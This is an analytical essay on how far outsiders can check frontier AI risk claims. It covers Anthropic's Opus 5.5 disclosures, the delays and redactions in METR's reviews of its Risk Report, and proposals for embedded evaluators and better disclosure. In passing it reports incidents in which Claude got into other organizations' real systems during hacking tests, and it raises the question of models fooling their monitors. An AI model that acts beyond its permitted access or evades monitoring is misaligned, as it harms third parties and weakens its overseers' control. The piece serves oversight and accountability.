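In biology, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with a reference model, Mythos 5.1. It found that the two differed only modestly and that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. This claim is specific enough for a specialist to question. But it depends on the assessment of Mythos 5.1, which is itself in doubt because the experts who examined that model generally used an earlier helpful-only copy that may have been weaker than the released version.

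Anthropic could not have claimed that Opus 5.5 was no more capable at hacking than Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, because it matched or beat both on every hacking test in the system card. The company saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. A reader would need to know how Anthropic tried to elicit such capabilities to judge how hard it looked.

The conclusion on misalignment has a weaker basis. Anthropic wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm remained low, citing its August Risk Report. That report covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The period therefore ended before Opus 5 launched and 69 days before Opus 5.5 launched. When Anthropic cited the report in September, METR had not yet published either of its reviews of the report.

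Anthropic also wrote that outside testing was "consistent with" its view that AI had not yet doubled its pace of development in a sustained way. METR (2026) had asked a related question, whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic or would do so with Opus 5.5. It used five tasks, including a budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR stated that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. Its testing therefore did not confirm Anthropic's view.

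Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its outside testers "included" the two in the table, so the list may be incomplete. That uncertainty matters for a September launch because that month the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them.

The last question should be asked again some months later. Anthropic said its stricter jailbreak safeguards are temporary while it works to reduce false alarms. If it relaxes them, September's safeguard tests will no longer apply to the current product. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, argues that a seller can change the quality of a hosted model through controls that buyers can't see, and that nobody outside can check the comparisons on the launch page. He overstates the problem a little, because customers can rerun public benchmarks and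 would probably notice a large change. But they can't test for dangerous capabilities this way, because they don't have a copy without safeguards.

### How late the outside reviews came

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on unreleased models and on the company's review before internal use, so it can fill gaps that a system card leaves. Outsiders must still take most of it on trust until someone independent examines it. METR reviewed two sections, and its reviews arrived late.

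| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the coverage date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 15 | Coverage date of the Risk Report | 0 |
| July 24 | Anthropic launches Opus 5 | 9 |
| August 12 | METR's access for the second review begins | 28 |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report | 30 |
| September 22 | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 | 69 |
| October 20 | METR publishes its review on misalignment | 97 |
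| October 29 | METR's access ends | 106 |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review on automated research | 113 |
| November 9 | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.2 | 117 |

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would have roughly doubled between the coverage date and the second review. A customer who read that review on the day it appeared was reading about models from July, and Anthropic launched a stronger model four days later.

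Anthropic took 30 of the 113 days to publish the Risk Report, the most its policy allows. METR then spent most of the remaining time investigating. It published a week after its access ended, so redaction after that point can't have added much time.

The delay in the October review is harder to explain. METR's staff wrote it from a single document and called it relatively lightweight, but it came out 67 days after the Risk Report. In March, METR (2026) had published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 only 29 days after the date of the version it examined. If a company gave reviewers a near-final draft a month before publication, a review of this kind could appear on the same day as the report.

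### What METR concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and they found the Risk Report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

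Good safeguards might protect against next year's models too, but a conclusion based on models' limited ability stops holding as they improve.

The reviewers had only the internal version of the Risk Report to work from. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed only minor wording and some details of method after its comments.

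METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, the warning applied more than two months before the Opus 5.5 card, in which Anthropic reported no sustained doubling.

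METR had far better access for this work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw internal performance data, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. METR's central estimate was that the pace of improvement had about doubled, but this fell to 1.4 times the previous pace when it included other companies' models. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

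METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. So nobody outside Anthropic tested whether the unreleased models' scores were right in this exercise.

Brinsa also compares the public and private versions of the Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. The public description accurately summarized the central estimate but did not show how close the company thought it was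 to a threshold.

Readers can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR was allowed to disclose that it had left evidence out, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase Brinsa quotes. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

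It is reasonable to redact for that reason, especially if one worries about a race between companies. It also means the redactions will tend to be heaviest where a company is moving fastest, which is where outsiders most need the evidence.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and accepted its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But METR had serious complaints about the argument, which relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but evidence from after the launch, including its own tests, persuaded it. Regulators should therefore read a reviewer's reasons as well as its conclusion.

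### Placing evaluators inside companies

Evaluators who already work inside a company could start sooner, because they would know the systems, have security clearance and see a new model when the staff do. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has.

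Part of the argument is that outsiders can't examine some risks without seeing the company's own systems. An evaluator sending prompts through an interface can measure what a model knows, but can't find out whether the company reviews its agents' actions or which passwords those agents hold. GovAI also expects better security, which makes sense if evaluators study sensitive material on the company's machines without taking copies elsewhere.

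GovAI recommends that companies begin the assessment now, starting with how they monitor internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The assessment would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise urgent concerns.

Quarterly reports alone would not make the public much better informed than it was in November. An event from the first week of a quarter would be about 13 weeks old when the report appeared, close to the 97 days of the October review. The greater benefit would come between reports, when an evaluator who noticed a problem could raise it at once. The route for raising urgent concerns is therefore at least as important as the publishing schedule. GovAI treats that route as one of seven design questions, along with others such as how long an assessment lasts and what evaluators may disclose.

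According to GovAI, chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting assessments by outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier company do so, and committed Anthropic without waiting for the others. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.

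Anthropic began to carry this out on October 15. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space, and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) also reports the arrangement and notes that it raises questions about independence.

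Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had got into other organizations' real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before the model's launch in February, but the public didn't learn of it until September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

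### Doubts about independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't withdraw.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

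The objection about power is the strongest. METR's reviews are good evidence that it doesn't simply approve what companies tell it. It called the evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November it contradicted Anthropic on a threshold. METR also accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies provide free access and computing. But a group that has published criticism may still hesitate over a finding that could end its access, and outsiders wouldn't see that hesitation. Six people also can't watch everything at a company of Anthropic's size.

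The terms have varied from one engagement to the next, so a reader should check them each time.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | The company's control over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Interface for 10 business days | Anthropic could edit it; METR signed off on the result |
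| Review on misalignment, October | Internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact it, and did neither |
| Review on automated research, November | Private Risk Report, internal data, interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

The November terms are better for readers than the earlier ones. A veto can keep the public from ever learning that a review existed. If the reviewer may announce a redaction, readers can at least learn that something is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

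Most of these doubts have a practical remedy. A law could give evaluators a right of access that a company can't revoke, or a regulator could choose and pay them. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit friendships with staff, though each new team would need time to learn the systems. Until such changes are made, embedded evaluators can provide useful information but can't enforce anything.

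### What published documents cannot show

No document can reveal a problem that the company hasn't noticed. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons help in May 2025. Its August Risk Report disclosed that, until April 2026, these filters had not run on about 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web considered this more serious than the higher misalignment rating that led most news coverage. Anthropic launched at least four models in those eleven months. Red teamers could have tested the filters thoroughly at every launch without finding the gap, because a test of how well a filter works can't detect traffic that never passes through it.

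thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses other disclosures from the same report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that reports such things looks worse than one that keeps quiet. Outsiders should be careful not to punish the more open company for it, since a short list of incidents may only mean that nobody searched.

Outsiders also can't confirm from published documents that a list of models is complete. The August report disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release. Without the report, an outsider counting launches would not have known the model existed.

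### Which disclosures would help most

Charnock and colleagues list 15 or so example disclosures about models in internal use. Several would help with the questions that a system card is most likely to leave open:

- whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, and where their dangerous abilities differ widely;
- what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to internal models;
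- how long agents usually work without human direction;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- whether testers have tried to make a model fool its monitors.

One proposal is for companies to publish benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Outsiders could then compare internal models with public ones without waiting for a launch. The proposal acknowledges that its two suggested benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be too easy for the strongest models, so companies would need harder ones.

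Some of these disclosures could help competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies share facts about a model's family with auditors and regulators first, and with the public after a short delay.

Their table omits the date when staff first got access to a model, which should be near the top of the list. Brinsa points out that METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, so that it could place them on the same timeline as public ones. Once a company has announced a model, that date is of little use to a competitor. A journalist could subtract it from the launch date to get the length of internal use, and compare it with the test dates to see what the company knew when that use began.

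A system card could also include a table that lists, for every dangerous capability test, the checkpoint, the dates, the hours of elicitation and whether the result was new. The testers must already have this information, and publishing it would reveal almost nothing about how the company trains its models.

Companies could also publish the same conclusions they write in private, at no commercial cost. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the measurements behind its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research, but it had much less reason to leave out that the estimate was just under 2 and might plausibly be higher.
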